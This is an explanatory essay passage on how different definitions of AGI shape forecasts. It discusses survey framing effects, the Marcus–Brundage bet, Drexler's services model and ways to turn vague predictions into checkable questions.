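The form of a question can change the dates people give even when the event is the same. AI Impacts has found that people give later dates when it names a year and asks for a probability than when it names a probability and asks for a year. In the newest survey, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it could not fully explain the gap. The gap is better evidence that respondents have no settled date in mind than that one definition is decades harder to meet.

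In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each kind of progress. The two can differ, since someone who is 70% sure it will rain tomorrow may still guess that 99% of people will agree afterwards that it rained. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the question, partly because even the "slow" scenario came close to AGI. The institute corrected its report, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge. Its AGI question also depends on what the panel will agree on, so a forecaster has to guess both when a system will arrive and how soon other experts will accept it as AGI.

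### When two forecasts only seem to disagree

Suppose one person forecasts AGI in 2028 and another in 2050. If the first means Legg's minimal AGI and the second means the Forecasting Research Institute's version, they may expect the same machines to be built at the same times. Legg expects "full AGI", which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new theories in physics, to come some years after minimal AGI.

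Definitions also determine which evidence should change a forecast. A robot that assembles a model Ferrari should greatly change the "general" date on Metaculus, but it has no direct bearing on a definition limited to non-physical work. A fall in the price of running AI models is relevant to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which limits cost, but not to Legg's. Greg Brockman's remark that he thinks AGI is here would not settle either Metaculus question, because he did not say that any system met the conditions.

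Large sums of money have also depended on how AGI is defined, so the companies involved need a definition even if scientists can do without one. OpenAI's agreements with its main investor, Microsoft, once gave Microsoft different rights before and after AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

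### The Marcus–Brundage bet

One way to find out whether two people disagree is to have them write down a bet. On 30 December 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did this with ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

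1. follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
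7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 must involve little or no human help. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The terms allow roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will have broad discretion to decide the result. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because robotics would have made the result depend on hardware and on a field Brundage had followed less closely.

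Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would normally make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. However, both promised to give away their full stakes whatever happens, so the result determines only who chooses the charities. Marcus also warned readers not to infer his confidence from the odds.

Brundage can lose only two tasks, so even if AI succeeds at everything else, it must also manage at least one of the three that call for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Progress on task 10 has been rapid, with models helping to write machine-checked proofs of major results, and Astra's record with unfamiliar games is encouraging for task 4. It is less clear whether the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 count towards task 9. The Nobel Prizes do not cover mathematics, and Levent Alpöge did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis himself, so judges might not accept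 that proof.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus pointed to these criteria when Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage still has over a year to run. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but it is from January 2025 and only 54 people took part.

Brundage and Marcus agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it because, as one reader commented below the announcement, very few people could write a Pulitzer-worthy book or make a Nobel-worthy discovery. A machine could match most adults at every mental task and still lose the bet for Brundage, so a win for Marcus would not rule out that AGI by Legg's definition had arrived.

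### Why a vague target may be good enough

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared talk of AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver starting from the other side of the country does not need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, or whether she is going to Oakland or San Jose. The route is the same for days, and the vague destination becomes a problem only when she arrives.

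In 2016 the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey put machines that could do every task 45 years away, so a difference of three or four years between definitions would have changed little. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though it considered none of them especially reliable. A government deciding only whether to start preparing could have used any of the definitions.

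The forecast dates are closer now, so if they are roughly right, forecasters need to specify which definition they mean. In October 2026, the "weakly general" date was ten months away and the "general" date was 38 months after that, so the gap between the two was almost four times as long as the wait for the nearer date.

However, agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement. The Cybernews survey gave all its respondents the same definition, but 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Some presumably disagreed about what counts as a "wide range" of tasks or a "well-trained" person.

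### Forecasting something else

Many forecasters prefer to avoid the term AGI. One alternative is "transformative AI", usually defined as AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition depends on the AI's effects, so forecasters don't have to decide how general the system is. But those effects may become clear only years after the system is built.

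Others prefer to forecast automated AI research, because it could speed up everything else. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Forecasters can make questions about this speed-up fairly precise. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting many kinds of events, gave 8%, but estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

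In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed adding a time limit to the definition of AGI. A system is a "one-minute AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have one minute for each task, and a "one-month AGI" if it beats them when they have a month. Forecasters would then give a separate date for each time limit, because long projects need planning and memory that short questions do not. METR's time horizon is similar, but it is measured mainly on software tasks, whereas Ngo's definition would require tests in most kinds of mental work.

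Narrower forecasts are easier still to check. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on how well language models did text-based tasks from real jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect that by 2030 models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute also prefers specific questions where it can find them, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

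Forecasts about precisely defined events can be checked more directly than forecasts about AGI, so their errors show up sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. If either of the proofs announced in autumn 2026 holds up, AI reached this milestone about 14 years before that deadline.

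Some ambiguity remains even then. At the start of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that this was clearly wrong, but when she scored the prediction for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed. An AI system might write a paper good enough for such a journal but nobody might submit it, and a journal might take more than a year to decide whether to accept a paper.

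### Large effects without a general machine

All this matters more if AI could have very large effects without AGI, as the engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job. To build a program that reads X-rays, for example, one service might collect images, another might design a network, and a third might test the result, each stopping when its job was done. Services could increasingly make new services, so the collection could expand until it covered every task people wanted done, without any single machine that learned everything and pursued its own goals.

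Whether Drexler's collection would count as AGI depends on the definition. It would meet the AI Impacts definition, which requires only that machines can do every task. It would not meet the criteria of either Metaculus question, because both require one unified system, and Brundage might lose his bet if AI took this form.

A common reply to Drexler is that some jobs are hard to split into separate tasks. Running a company requires understanding how a problem in the factory affects a negotiation with a bank, and a single planner that kept track of everything might do better than a group of separate services. AI development has also partly contradicted him, since companies now build many products on one broad model instead of training a separate system for each. But Drexler had allowed for services with wide knowledge, because even good translation requires it. His deeper claim was that wide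 knowledge need not come with open-ended goals, and most people who use a language model to translate a letter or check a contract still give it a limited task.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to think AI could have large effects without AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, because a few very confident people can pull up an average, but this difference is what one would expect if the experts think a system far short of the institute's definition could transform society.

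Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the first nuclear test, an unmistakable event whose consequences followed within weeks. They argued that no ability of an AI system would have such sudden effects, because companies, hospitals and courts take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. The date when a system meets an ability-based definition of AGI is therefore a poor guide to when the effects will come, and nobody can tell on the day of a system's release whether it meets a definition based on effects.

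This argument is convincing about the wider economy, where factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. It is weaker for AI research, because a company can use its own AI to automate its research without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold, the most important effects could come before the technology has spread at all. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has slow steps too, such as long experiments and tests in the real world. But the possibility of such early effects gives forecasters a reason to watch automated research closely, however they define AGI.

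### One vague forecast as three questions

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist by around the end of 2025. Marcus disagreed in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes of a bet to $10 million. Musk's forecast could mean that a machine would learn new things better than anyone, do professional work better than anyone, or have effects that no person could have. Each reading can be turned into a question about whether this will happen by the end of 2028.

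**Learning.** Will one publicly available AI model complete at least 45 of 50 new computer games, using no more actions in each than the best of ten first-time human players? An organisation independent of the model's developer would make the games, keep them secret until the test, and connect every model to them in the same way.

The question about work is whether one commercial system will outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of tasks in each of 20 non-physical occupations, at no more than five times their cost. The organisers would pick the occupations at random and choose 20 tasks from each. Experienced people in the field would judge the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

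One forecasting question about AI's effects is whether the World Bank will report growth of more than 7% in world output for any year up to 2028, with no fall in output the year before. The second condition excludes recoveries like that of 2021, when growth was high mainly because the pandemic had reduced output in 2020. The threshold is close to the 7.4% growth that a small group of forecasters on Metaculus expects five years after AGI.

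By Musk's original deadline, the answer to all three questions would have been no. The best program in the 2025 preview of ARC Prize's games scored under 13%, no system came near the standard for professional work, and the world economy grew by about 3%. For 2028, the answers could easily differ from one another. Someone impressed by Astra might put the probability of a yes at 80% for the learning question, 25% for the work question and 3% for the growth question, and so disagree with Marcus about only one of them.

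Answering the question about work would take a lot of skilled labour. If each task took a week and ten professionals attempted all 400, the human side of the comparison alone would need 4,000 weeks, or about 83 years of one person's working life. Using tasks that take an hour would reduce the labour, but it would leave out the long projects on which models are more likely to fail.
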